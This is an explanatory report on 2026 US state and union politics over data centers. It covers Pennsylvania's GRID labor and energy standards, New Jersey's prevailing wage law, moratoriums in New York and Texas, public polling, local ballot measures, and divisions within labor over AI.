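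By February 2026 Shapiro was more cautious. He said in his budget address that residents had "real concerns" about data centers, and he offered faster permits and tax credits to developers that met his standards, which included hiring and training local workers. City & State Pennsylvania reported that Joe Pittman, the state Senate majority leader, was interested. Pittman said the idea that data centers should bring their own power supply "seems to make a lot of sense".

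Shapiro released the full standards on May 27 under the name GRID (Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development). Plautz reported that Shapiro's administration had written them with union leaders. *Governor Shapiro Releases Full Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards*, from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office, also credits local leaders, industry and environmental groups with input.

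To earn certification, a developer must invest at least $250 million and create at least 200 construction jobs at the prevailing wage. By the fourth year, it must have at least 50 jobs that pay 125 percent of the state's average wage. It must also submit hiring and training plans that encourage local recruitment, including through registered apprenticeships.

Pennsylvania's minimum of 200 construction jobs is low for a big project. A site the size of the Stargate campus in Michigan could meet it with 8 percent of its crew. The rule, as the governor's office words it, doesn't clearly require the prevailing wage for the rest of the crew. It also doesn't require a project labor agreement, so a non-union contractor could still win the work.

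The energy rules are more demanding. Developers must build, bring online or buy enough new generating capacity to meet their demand, and pay for any grid upgrades they cause. A share of that capacity, rising to 32 percent in 2035, must come from clean sources in Pennsylvania that can run whenever the grid needs them.

In May, GRID was still voluntary. Certified projects could use the state's fast-track permit program, and Shapiro also wanted the legislature to limit the sales tax exemption on data center equipment to those projects. His office projected that the exemption would cost the state more than $517 million a year by 2030–31, so tying it to certification would give developers a strong reason to accept the labor terms.

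### The August order

The Pennsylvania House passed the GRID rules as a bill with votes from both parties, but the Senate didn't take it up. On August 18, Shapiro signed an executive order instead. "The Senate has refused to even bring it up for a vote," he said, as quoted by Power Magazine, adding that Pittman, the majority leader, had no intention of regulating data center development. Pittman had sounded more open in February, though he had praised only the idea that data centers should supply their own power.

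The Pennsylvania Governor's Office (2026) said in its announcement that the order directed the state's environmental department to review permit applications only from developers with a binding commitment to GRID and local approval. The text of *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) is less strict. It covers new applications for data centers with a peak demand above 25 megawatts and gives developers two ways to proceed.

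If a developer signs a legally binding agreement to follow GRID, the department reviews its applications as they come in, but issues permits only once the project has all its local zoning and land development approvals. A developer that doesn't sign can still apply, but the department won't start reviewing its applications until it has those approvals and any water permits it needs. The developer then has to wait until the department has reviewed every application for the project, and the state's guarantee of a timely decision doesn't apply.

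A company can refuse the labor terms if it is willing to wait longer. It would also lose the sales tax exemption because, under the order, the revenue department must require new applicants to comply with GRID. Shapiro had asked the legislature in May to make that change. By doing it himself, he may have given developers grounds for a legal challenge, although the order applies only "to the extent permitted by applicable law".

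The order also took away GRID's main reward by barring data centers from the fast-track program, even if they meet every standard. Under the order, a developer that signs gets ordinary treatment and the tax break, while one that doesn't sign gets slower treatment and no tax break.

### Why the unions supported it

NABTU's McGarvey called the order a "reasonable, measured approach", according to *A Model for the Nation* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026). Brent Booker, general president of the Laborers, also endorsed it. Both want more than it provides. McGarvey asked for strong labor standards "through project labor agreements", and a project labor agreement was the first of Booker's five principles for data centers. The others were community benefits, environmental protection, local hiring and no increase in power bills.

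In Colorado and Illinois, the unions had warned that stricter rules would send projects to other states. Energy analysts told Good (2026), writing for S&P Global, that Shapiro's order could likewise push data centers out of Pennsylvania, but the unions supported it. Unlike Colorado, Pennsylvania already had a sales tax exemption, and any developer that met the conditions could keep using it.

The unions may also have feared a pause on data center development. Shapiro's Republican opponent in the governor's race, Stacy Garrity, had called for one, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs wide-ranging executive order reining in data center development*. McGarvey contrasted Shapiro's approach with "the blanket moratoriums imposed in other states". If the realistic choice was between GRID and a pause, a union could reasonably accept GRID even if it meant losing a few projects.

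The order stays in force until a governor changes or rescinds it, so a later governor could remove the labor terms without a vote. That gives the unions a reason to keep pressing for a law.

### Muth's complaint and Bair's advice

State Senator Katie Muth complained that a weaker, union-backed bill drew Democrats away from hers. Her claim is hard to check because Levy doesn't name the competing bill or compare the two. But Plautz reported that union opposition helped defeat data center regulation in Pennsylvania this year, which supports Muth's account of the unions' influence.

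Muth's bill would probably have failed in the Senate even if the unions had stayed out. The Senate wouldn't vote on the GRID bill, which was less strict and had passed the House with support from both parties. The competition may still have mattered within her own party, because Democrats have little reason to risk a fight with the unions over a stronger bill once they have one that both the governor and the unions can accept.

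Bair tells opponents that communities should ask for what they need. "If you don't ask, you're never gonna get," he told Levy. GRID formalizes this by requiring certified developers to sign community benefit agreements, binding contracts that can cover noise, traffic, air quality and money for local priorities. *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), advice to clients from the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists these agreements among the requirements that could reshape how companies develop data centers in the state.

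The August order also helps towns follow Bair's advice. The state won't issue permits for a new project that lacks local approval, so a developer has more reason to settle with the town early. The order bars state agencies under the governor from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centers, which should make it easier for residents to learn what a company is planning.

Lancaster, Pennsylvania, has already negotiated such an agreement for data centers, which Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* examines as a model. But the AI Now Institute's *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* argues that these contracts "pale in comparison to legislation" because each covers only one project. A town with a good lawyer may benefit while a neighboring town gets nothing. For residents, Bair's advice therefore does not fully replace the kind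 of statewide rules Muth wanted.

### New Jersey's wage law

New Jersey's construction unions got their terms into law before the state adopted most of its other data center rules. The EAS Carpenters Union's *Carpenters Turn Local Organizing Into Statewide Prevailing Wage Law* (2026) traces the law to a dispute in Vineland, in the south of the state. According to the union, developers building a large data center there had brought in outside workers and labor brokers, who supply crews, instead of hiring local tradespeople. The Carpenters responded with an ad and a letter in the local paper, then worked with two leading Democrats, Senator Paul Sarlo and Assembly Majority Leader Lou Greenwald, on a statewide bill.

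Sponsors introduced the bill on December 1, 2025, and FastDemocracy's *S 4928* records a final Senate vote of 28 to 11 on January 12, 2026. Governor Phil Murphy signed it on January 20, in one of his last acts in office.

Plautz describes the law as setting wage and labor conditions for tax breaks, but it seems to go further. According to the New Jersey Department of Community Affairs' *Local Finance Notice 2026-13* (2026), which explained the law to local officials, contractors must pay the prevailing wage on any data center designed to use five megawatts or more if construction starts on or after March 1, 2026. The notice doesn't limit this to projects that receive a tax break. Before the law, whether a data center came under the state's prevailing wage act depended on the facts of each case, according to Lindabury's *New Jersey Employment Law Update for 2026*.

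Several other provisions deal with the kind of hiring the Carpenters complained about in Vineland. Contractors can't use temporary labor services unless the workers are in registered apprenticeships. A contractor is liable if one of its subcontractors underpays a worker, so it can't avoid the wage rule by hiring through a broker. Every worker needs safety training and a drug test, and every contractor needs a good safety record and a bond worth at least 150 percent of its contract. These rules probably favor established firms, both union and non-union, over small newcomers.

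The law doesn't reserve the work for union members. "Prevailing wage doesn't guarantee us the work, but it levels the playing field," said Jonathan Young, the Carpenters' political director. The state allows and encourages project labor agreements on projects of 25 megawatts or more. The law probably came too late to change anything at Vineland, where construction was already underway.

Construction unions don't always defend developers. In their Vineland campaign, the Carpenters publicly criticized one for not hiring their members, but they didn't ask the state to stop the project.

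### Sherrill's standards

Murphy's successor, Mikie Sherrill, also a Democrat, announced her own plan on May 27, the day Shapiro released GRID. The plan aimed to have data centers pay for their power, report their energy and water use, negotiate benefits with towns, and use local trades at prevailing wages. The last aim was already law for most projects.

Plautz wrote in June that New Jersey's pending bills on energy and costs had a limited chance of passing without labor's support. On July 7, Sherrill signed one that puts large data centers in a separate class of electricity customers so that others don't subsidize them. Data centers that need 100 megawatts or more have to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they request, even if they use less, for at least ten years, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons.

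On August 27, Sherrill signed a law that requires twice-yearly reports on energy and water use. She also ended a $500 million tax credit program for AI data centers, News From The States reported. New Jersey's wage rule still covers new data centers that get no credit, whereas a rule limited to subsidized projects stops helping workers when the subsidy ends.

The New Jersey Governor's Office said Sherrill had "delivered on all four pillars" of her plan. It also said the new guidance for towns outlined project labor agreement "requirements", though the guidance describes these agreements as optional.

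In *Governor Sherrill's data center bills aren't guardrails. They're green lights* (2026), commentator Jeff Tittel argues that the new rules are too weak and that reporting does little to slow development. He also points out that CoreWeave kept a $250 million award under the credit program. That is half of the program's value, so ending the program saved less than the headline figure suggests. His criticism of the reporting law is fair, but the July law on power costs could affect developers' plans much more.

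Sherrill has rejected a moratorium, but more than three dozen New Jersey towns have voted to block new data centers. The statewide rules therefore haven't satisfied all opponents of the projects.

### Labor terms elsewhere

Twelve other states attach wage or labor requirements to their tax incentives for data centers, according to a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures that Plautz cites. Lawmakers proposed more such conditions in 2026. The table gives their latest status, as reported by Plautz in June or MultiState in July.

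| Proposal | Labor terms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the People Act (US Senate) | Labor standards, with incentives for data centers to supply their own power | Introduced in January |
| California SB 887 | Binding benefit agreement with community groups, which can include unions | Under consideration in July |
| Michigan SB 1048 | Registered apprenticeships, prevailing wages and a union contract | Under consideration in July |
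| Michigan HB 5777 | Prevailing wages on large projects with state incentives | Under consideration in July |
| Minnesota HF 4153 | Prevailing wages as a condition of tax incentives | Under consideration in July |
| Washington HB 2655 | Prevailing wages as a condition of tax exemptions | Considered, but not law by July |
| Maryland HB 1532 | Use of local workers as far as possible | Enacted without this requirement |

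The California bill appears to be the one Plautz attributes to State Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat. It would speed up permits for data centers that meet environmental and labor standards and don't pass their costs on to other customers. An IBEW local supported it early on. Like the first version of GRID, it offers developers speed in return for better terms. Shapiro withdrew GRID's offer in August, which may discourage other governors from making a similar one.

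Michigan's SB 1048 would give unions more leverage than a tax condition does, because regulators couldn't approve a special power contract for a data center without the labor terms. At Saline Township, the state approved the power contracts four months before McGarvey announced the labor agreement, whereas the bill would have required the labor commitment first.

Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, introduced the federal proposal. He told Plautz that he had involved the building trades and the Laborers in drafting it. His bill would encourage data centers to provide their own power, cover the extra costs they create and meet labor standards. Van Hollen said that data centers could raise costs for "the very workers who would benefit from the jobs they create". If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, he will have to reintroduce it.

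### Who bargains for the neighbors?

Van Hollen's point that a construction worker is also an electricity customer is similar to one that two Columbia University professors make about unions in general. In *Democratic Abundance*, a paper for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Andrias and Hertel-Fernandez (2026) respond to the "abundance agenda", the idea that too many rules and veto points stop the country from building enough housing, transport and clean energy. The idea is associated with the writers Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. The professors agree that the country should build more, but they argue that companies' economic and political power is at least as big an obstacle as procedure, and that unions can help counter it.

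The professors also discuss how union bargaining can go wrong. US labor law leads unions to bargain mostly with one employer or over one project at a time, which gives a union good reason to get as much as it can from that project, even if other people bear the cost. Their main example is New York's Second Avenue Subway, which cost 8 to 12 times as much as a baseline drawn from European projects. Overstaffing was one of several causes. The professors think unions that expect little future work will naturally push for the best terms on the current project.

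The subway comparison only partly fits data centers, because the public paid for the subway's extra labor, while a technology company pays for union labor on its own data center. The neighbors face other problems, such as noise, water use and higher power bills. A union that bargains only over wages and hiring has no particular reason to reduce these, so a good labor agreement can leave the neighbors no better off.

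One remedy in the paper is for unions to bargain across whole regions or industries. The professors draw on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a group representing a large part of society has to take more account of the harm its demands cause, because its own members suffer some of it. They want unions to represent their members as renters, parents and energy customers as well as workers. The IBEW already does a little of this when it asks data center owners to pay their share of energy costs. Its members have good reason to care, because data centers account for $29.4 billion in charges to customers of the regional grid, or 46 percent of the total across four power auctions, according to Shapiro's order.

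Slow Boring's *Union enthusiasts should support abundance*, a reply to the paper, doubts that unions will change in this way. It argues that labor should instead adopt more of the abundance agenda, and that the paper underestimates the pressures of union politics, since "the union's job is always to ask for more." This is a serious objection to relying on the building trades to protect neighbors, and it strengthens the case for giving neighbors their own representatives.

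The professors also want wider participation. They accept that the people who attend zoning meetings are often unrepresentative, but they would bring in those who are missing rather than limit public input. The paper mentions data centers only briefly, warning that their unchecked spread, without good jobs and at the expense of local resources, could cause a backlash. Andrias was more specific, telling Plautz that residents and other workers' groups should join the talks early.

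Pennsylvania's GRID requires public meetings and early consultation with municipal leaders. In New Jersey, the town and the developer normally negotiate the benefit agreement. The state advises towns to listen to residents, building trades and nonprofits and encourages public hearings, but it doesn't make any of these groups a party to the agreement.

Two older New Jersey business incentive programs, Aspire and Emerge, give residents a stronger role. A town must hold a public hearing before it signs a benefit agreement under either program. A committee of residents and community groups then monitors the agreement, and the state can take back tax credits if the company breaks it. New Jersey recommends that towns use these programs as a guide for data center agreements but doesn't require it.

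## State pauses, local ballots and the American Infrastructure Alliance

Until the summer of 2026, construction unions got their best results when bills failed. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium, and legislators in Colorado and Illinois did not pass the measures that unions opposed. In July, governors began halting approvals by executive order, which left the unions no bill to block. In November, voters in dozens of towns adopted restrictions.

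### New York's one-year pause

On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, ordered a one-year pause on new data centers above 50 megawatts, the first statewide pause in the country. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reported that the legislature had passed a moratorium bill in June but Hochul had not signed it. Her order would give officials time to write guidelines protecting residents and the environment, according to CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*.

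Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) valued the halted projects at $10 billion, less than the $16 billion expected cost of the Stargate campus in Saline Township. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Long and Webb that the industry's real worry "isn't New York specifically, it is the precedent" for other states. Legislators in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills that year, but only those in Maine and New York had reached a governor.

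President Trump called the order a "terrible decision" that would send jobs and tax revenue elsewhere (King, 2026, *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium*), an argument the building trades had made in Colorado and Illinois. Business groups also warned that it could harm the state (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*), as did contractors. One building expert said the order "sends a hell of a message" (Thibault, 2026, *New York contractors decry state’s data center moratorium, the nation’s first*).

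There is little public record of how New York's building trades responded to Hochul's pause, though they had much the same work to lose as the contractors. They may have lobbied her privately, or avoided a fight with a governor who influences a lot of other construction in the state. Her pause was also easier to accept than Maine's, which would have applied to data centers of 20 megawatts or more and lasted until November 2027.

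### Texas halts approvals

Texas has far more data center work to lose. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had been a "cheerleader" for the industry, in Nichols's words, and had celebrated a $40 billion investment by Google. On August 3 he announced that the state would approve no more data centers until regulators had audited the proposed ones, according to ABC13 Houston's *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026). A few weeks later he said the companies had "dug their own grave".

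Abbott cited the electric grid as his reason. ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, was reviewing requests for about 474 gigawatts of new demand, more than five times the record peak. About 90 percent of the requests came from data centers, according to KSL's *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit*. Developers will probably never build many of these projects, since they often apply for more sites than they need. The audit required them to disclose their ownership, power and water use, tax incentives and plans to limit local harm.

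Because the August order worked through the process for connecting to the grid, it exposed about 300 large data centers to possible delays but left many other projects unaffected (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026). On September 21, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. Cobler described this as the latest in a series of escalating efforts to slow development before the November election (*Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, 2026). The state's environmental agency would issue no permits to data centers until it had the results of ERCOT's audit, which could last until December (Lee, *Abbott slaps halt on Texas data center permits*, 2026).

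Texas officials left an automated approval website running for a month after the pause began, then closed it and suspended 17 construction permits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas has suspended 17 data center construction permits*.

The Texas building trades' response is as poorly documented as New York's. Texas is a right-to-work state, and its construction unions have less political influence than those in Illinois or Pennsylvania, so Abbott had less reason to consult them. He was probably more concerned about his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, who had called on him to impose a moratorium. The clearest response from construction unions came in late September, when five national unions joined a campaign that ran an advertisement appealing to Abbott. "Texas shouldn't choose between protecting what matters and building what's next," its narrator said.

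### How many states have paused?

Labor Notes counted five states that had suspended data center approvals by early December. New York and Texas are clearly two of them, but the other three are hard to confirm. In early September, Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) discussed New Hampshire, Arizona, Kansas, Ohio and Oklahoma as states where a pause could come next, and some of them may have paused approvals since.

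The total also depends on what counts as a suspension. Pennsylvania's August order makes some developers wait longer, but the state can still approve their projects. Illinois suspended new tax breaks rather than permits. The governors elected in November can't account for the missing states, because most don't take office until January.

Local pauses are easier to establish than state ones. By August 5, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

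### What the polls measured

Poll results varied considerably on how unpopular data centers were, partly because the questions differed. In a national survey published in July by America Is All In (2026), a coalition that campaigns for climate action, 39 percent of respondents viewed data centers favorably, 35 percent viewed them unfavorably, and 26 percent weren't sure.

People were much more negative about having a data center nearby. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, heavy AI users were considerably less pessimistic than non-users about what AI would do to the country, but 60 percent of them still opposed local data centers, compared with 64 percent of non-users. So technology companies probably can't count on wider AI use to make their data centers more popular.

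Opinion of data centers also seems to have worsened during the year. A survey by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, and the polling firm Public First found a significant rise between January and July in the share of Americans who believed that data centers raised electricity bills, depleted water supplies and harmed the planet, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026). Respondents in several other countries, including India and Nigeria, strongly favored building more. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by KSL, only a third of Americans approved of the pace of construction.

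Two polls for the news service The Center Square asked voters to weigh data centers' local burdens against their national benefits. In June, 54 percent said more data centers weren't worth the strain on local electricity, water and infrastructure, according to Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026), while 29 percent said they were important for national security and competing with China. In August, 68 percent said communities should be able to limit data centers that strained local resources, and 22 percent said communities should accept the trade-offs for economic growth and the country's technological future.

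The August poll surveyed 2,533 registered voters through an opt-in online panel and text messages, according to The Center Square. Opt-in panels don't draw a random sample, but that alone can't explain a gap of 46 points. A better reason for caution is that the reported answers didn't mention construction jobs, the benefit the unions emphasize most, so the results weaken the argument about China more than the one about work.

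### Unions threaten to withhold support

By August, some construction unions were threatening to withhold campaign support from politicians who opposed data center projects. Some were also breaking with longtime allies to back candidates who favored construction, according to *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs*, Business Report's summary of a Wall Street Journal article. The summary doesn't name the unions or the politicians, so readers can't check whether anyone changed position as a result.

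Such a threat could work on a Democrat who expects a close race and relies on union money and volunteers. It works less well if the other candidate is no friendlier to data centers. In Texas, the unions could choose between a governor who had halted approvals and a challenger who wanted a moratorium. In Pennsylvania, Shapiro had imposed strict conditions on data centers, but his opponent had called for a pause. Maine's building trades had helped Graham Platner rise, and he had said Mills should sign the moratorium.

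In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown, a Democrat with long ties to organized labor, made opposition to data centers central to his campaign and called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that Brown won. If any construction unions withheld their support from him over this issue, it didn't prevent his victory.

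The industry's own election spending also had little visible effect, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Leading the Future, a super PAC, and linked groups spent millions of dollars on races from South Carolina to Arizona, and one affiliate concentrated on Ohio. A super PAC can spend unlimited money on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

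### The American Infrastructure Alliance

The unions and companies had meanwhile started planning for the next round of state legislation. On September 28 they launched the American Infrastructure Alliance, which Nichols described as a multimillion-dollar coalition. In its launch announcement, the alliance called itself the first nationwide coalition of labor and business in this field (American Infrastructure Alliance, 2026). Bomey described it as a partnership "to fight moratoriums".

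The alliance's four corporate backers are OpenAI, QTS, Blackstone and SoftBank Group. OpenAI needs the computing capacity, and QTS operates data centers. Blackstone, an investment firm, owns QTS and helped finance the campus in Saline Township. SoftBank's affiliate SB Energy is developing the campus in Pike County, Ohio. Microsoft, Meta and Google have their own arrangements with the building trades, but Nichols does not list them among the backers.

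Five of NABTU's 14 unions have joined: the IBEW, the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, SMART, the ironworkers and the insulators. All but the ironworkers represent the crafts that install power and cooling systems, so data centers are unusually valuable to them. The Laborers and the Operating Engineers are not on Nichols's list.

The alliance plans its first campaigns in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. New York, which had already imposed a pause, isn't among them. Texas had also imposed one, but its legislature would meet in 2027, and much more construction was at stake there. In South Carolina, Nancy Mace, a Republican member of Congress, had already supported a pause for the state, according to Long and Webb.

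In 2027 the alliance wants to work with state and local officials on standards and guardrails for data centers, and it hopes to avoid moratoriums in return. The founders were looking ahead to the 2027 legislative sessions and the 2028 presidential campaign, and Nichols reports that they did not design the alliance to spend heavily on the 2026 midterms. The unions would mainly contribute by getting their members to help convince officials that companies can build data centers responsibly.

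The offer makes sense to an official who wants rules but would rather not stop construction. It is less attractive to someone like Hochul, who ordered a pause to gain time to write the rules. Moratoriums may give the unions some leverage over their partners, because a company facing a ban has more reason to accept costly standards. The unions would lose that leverage if the alliance persuaded officials to rule out bans before the companies had agreed to anything specific.

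Nichols doesn't say what standards the alliance would accept, and its members may not agree on them. OpenAI and Blackstone would pay for much of what the IBEW and NABTU have requested on energy costs and project labor agreements. Michael Coleman, SMART's general president, said workers and communities "should have a seat at the table", but the five unions represent only the workers who build data centers. The coalition exposed tension with other parts of the labor movement, according to Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers*.

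Joining the alliance was also a change for Mark McManus, the pipefitters' president. In May he had defended his union's position by saying that data centers would get built whatever the union did, but an expensive campaign against moratoriums makes sense only if moratoriums can stop construction.

### The alliance's Ohio poll

In the alliance's own polling, 67 percent of Ohio respondents had an unfavorable opinion of data centers and 18 percent had a favorable one. Nichols says those numbers "flip" once the companies promise affordable power, new jobs and more tax money. He doesn't report the sample size, how the pollster chose the sample or the exact wording of the questions.

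The unfavorable result is believable even though the alliance paid for it. A group that promotes data centers has little reason to exaggerate how much people dislike them, although it could use bad numbers to help persuade backers to fund a campaign. An October poll by Bowling Green State University, cited by Trapnell, also found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

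The reversal deserves more skepticism. Campaigns commonly test messages by presenting an attractive promise and then asking the question again. The second answer shows what people would think if they believed the promise and heard no rebuttal. In a real dispute, opponents would ask how many permanent jobs the project offered and who would pay if electricity bills rose anyway. The alliance also had an interest in finding that promises of jobs and tax revenue work, because it was formed to make them.

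A survey by the Rainey Center, a think tank, gives some reason to doubt that pledges would be enough. The center is hardly hostile to data centers, since it says opposition is built on misinformation and "crumbles when voters get the facts". Yet 61 percent of respondents wanted Congress to turn a voluntary industry pledge into binding law, and only 15 percent thought the voluntary pledge was enough. Two-thirds supported requiring developers to sign community benefits agreements before construction. If voters elsewhere agree, the alliance would do better to support enforceable standards than to advertise promises.

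### The November ballot measures

On November 3, data centers lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an additional review of industrial projects, including data centers. That vote didn't approve a particular data center.

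Some measures banned all data centers and others only large ones. In Ohio, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury prohibited data centers using more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua approved outright bans, Trapnell reported. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan citizens' group, supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. In several of these places the restrictions won about 70 percent of the vote or more, according to Ruddock. Edgewater, Florida, also wrote a ban into its charter.

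In Piqua, a city of 20,000, Meta plans a $1 billion data center that could use up to 1.4 gigawatts. Voters there approved the ban and recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the project. Union support at a council meeting may do little to sway an official who expects to lose office for voting yes.

#### Why the totals differ

A later count has data centers losing 45 of 46 measures. Both totals leave room for one exception, so the simplest explanation is that the later count includes five more restrictions that passed. The Maine results suggest that the early count was incomplete. Excluding Ohio and Illinois, the early count has 13 measures for the other eight states, which *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) lists as California, Florida, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin. Each must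 have had at least one, so Maine can account for no more than six. But eight Maine towns adopted bans in the fall. If they all voted on November 3, the early count left out at least two of them.

Definitions can also change the total, though not the overall result. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes non-binding advisory questions and rules requiring voter approval, as long as the question concerns data centers. Its November count excludes votes from earlier in the year. Ruddock writes of direct votes in 13 states, not ten, and may be including earlier votes, such as the August referendum in Augusta Township, Michigan.

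#### What the votes say about the unions

There is very little evidence that construction unions campaigned on particular ballot measures. The election-week reports cover citizens' groups and industry money much more than the unions. The available evidence therefore can't show whether voters heard the unions' case and rejected it or, in many towns, hardly heard it.

The measures are also a poor sample of the country, because opponents are most likely to force a vote where they expect to win. According to Mahoney, more than half began as citizen initiatives, and 77 percent of voters across the measures rejected data center development. But an NBC News exit poll cited by Stanciuc avoids this problem, and 76 percent of voters in it said they would oppose a new data center in their community. Many of the measures would probably have passed even in places friendlier to data centers.

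The votes expose a weakness in the American Infrastructure Alliance's approach, though they don't test the alliance itself, which was five weeks old and planned to work mainly with officials in 2027. The building trades have had the most success with governors, legislators and council members, who may need union support at the next election. Residents voting on a ban don't need anything from the unions unless someone in their household works in construction.

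### The states the alliance faces in 2027

Democrats who had campaigned against the data center boom won the governor's races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, three of the alliance's seven target states. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has called for a statewide pause on construction. Democrats also gained control of Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, for the first time since 1996, Ruddock reported.

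These results could affect a large part of the industry's plans. After the election, Stock and Thornton (2026), in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting*, estimated that about 40 percent of planned capacity was in states that wanted a pause. Goldman Sachs put the share in states likely to restrict data centers at about 45 percent, according to Stanciuc. States that want a pause may not impose one, since a governor may have to persuade the legislature first.

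Texas will probably matter most to construction workers. Sites under construction there include the 1,820-megawatt Stargate Frontier and the 6,400-megawatt Nexus Hubbard, which is meant mostly for the AI company Anthropic. Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott, wants a moratorium that lasts until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Tax breaks may also be at risk, since Abbott had already proposed working with legislators to end the industry's financial incentives.

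The Texas legislature normally meets only every other year, and its next session ends in mid-2027. If it fails to pass the laws Hinojosa wants, her moratorium could continue until the 2029 session, unless she calls legislators back early or changes her terms. The unions benefited when legislators in Colorado and Illinois failed to agree on new rules, but in Texas they may need an agreement for new projects to go ahead.

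## Unions against data centers, and dissent among the builders

The construction unions in the American Infrastructure Alliance represent the workers who build data centers. Most union members in the United States do other work, and they are more likely to encounter AI as a program that sets their schedules or monitors them. Some of their unions have endorsed a federal moratorium on data center construction that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed in March 2026. Others want strict rules on AI but not a moratorium. The building trades also have critics among their own members, although it is hard to tell how many.

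| Organization | Members | Position on a moratorium | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Nurses United | Nurses | Endorsed the federal bill | Automated staffing and monitoring |
| American Association of University Professors (AAUP) | Professors | Endorsed the federal bill | Universities' contracts with AI companies |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Cabin crew | Wants a slowdown; reports differ on whether it endorsed the bill | Monitoring and job losses |
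| American Federation of Teachers (AFT) | Teachers | Doesn't support one | Safeguards on AI |
| AFL-CIO | 65 unions | Opposed | Rules on AI at work, union labor on sites |
| IBEW and the pipefitters' union | Construction and utility workers | Opposed, and lobbying against it | Construction work |

### Why nurses and public employees object

Labor Notes reports that national leaders of the nurses, flight attendants, and Office and Professional Employees unions have called for limits on data centers. They mostly want to fight automation, surveillance and employers' use of AI against unions.

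Nurses have had the most direct experience of this. Some hospitals use software to calculate how many hours of care a patient needs, which affects staffing, and to automate the handoff of patients between shifts. Hsu (2026) reported for NPR, in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, that nurses argue the software misses things an experienced nurse would see. In a fact sheet supporting the federal bill, National Nurses United (2026) also objects to hospitals' contracts with the software company Palantir. The union counts at least 15 hospital systems that use Palantir's products and cites hospital executives' claim that the company manages 21 percent of US hospital beds.

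The union has persuaded some hospitals to negotiate over these systems but, according to Hsu, hasn't been able to stop hospitals from using them. That may explain why it turned to data centers. In July it joined with a local of the United Electrical Workers in North Carolina to demand a statewide moratorium, along with enforceable rights for nurses and patients over decisions about care (National Nurses United).

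A moratorium is an indirect remedy for these problems. A hospital's staffing program already runs on existing data centers, so a pause on new ones wouldn't remove it. The pause would be more useful to nurses as pressure on legislators, who might agree to regulate AI in hospitals to restart construction.

Public employees have a different complaint, because a tax break for a data center can take money from the budgets that pay them. Labor Notes mentions that locals of teachers and home care workers have joined coalitions against data centers, often because of tax breaks. Delegates from Pennsylvania and Oregon submitted Resolution No. 23 to the August convention of AFSCME, the largest union of state and local government workers. In it, they oppose subsidies and ask AFSCME's affiliates to "consider supporting" state and local moratoriums where officials need time to study the effects. But they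 also call for prevailing wages, local hiring and registered apprenticeships on data center projects, which the building trades want too.

### Rules for AI without a moratorium

The Teamsters, who represent many truck and delivery drivers, are mainly fighting one use of AI, self-driving vehicles. Their president, Sean O'Brien, wants to keep robotaxis and autonomous trucks off the roads unless they carry a human "safety operator". Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, told Bomey that the whole point of a robotaxi is "to get rid of the driver", at the public's expense. The companies reply that human drivers cause too many deaths and injuries to justify keeping them once the technology is safer.

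The Teamsters can pursue this campaign without opposing data centers, and one of their Colorado locals registered against Senator Cathy Kipp's bill to regulate data centers. Arthur Wheaton, who directs labor studies at Cornell University's Buffalo center, told Bomey it was a misconception that all of labor had to agree. "One loses, the other might gain," he said.

The AFL-CIO has to represent both the workers who gain from AI and those who lose from it. At its June convention in Minneapolis, delegates adopted *Resolution 7* (2026), which accused "Big Tech billionaires" of pushing flawed and dangerous technology into every part of the economy. The delegates promised to campaign in every state for laws to protect people from AI's harms, and demanded that employers bargain over their use of AI.

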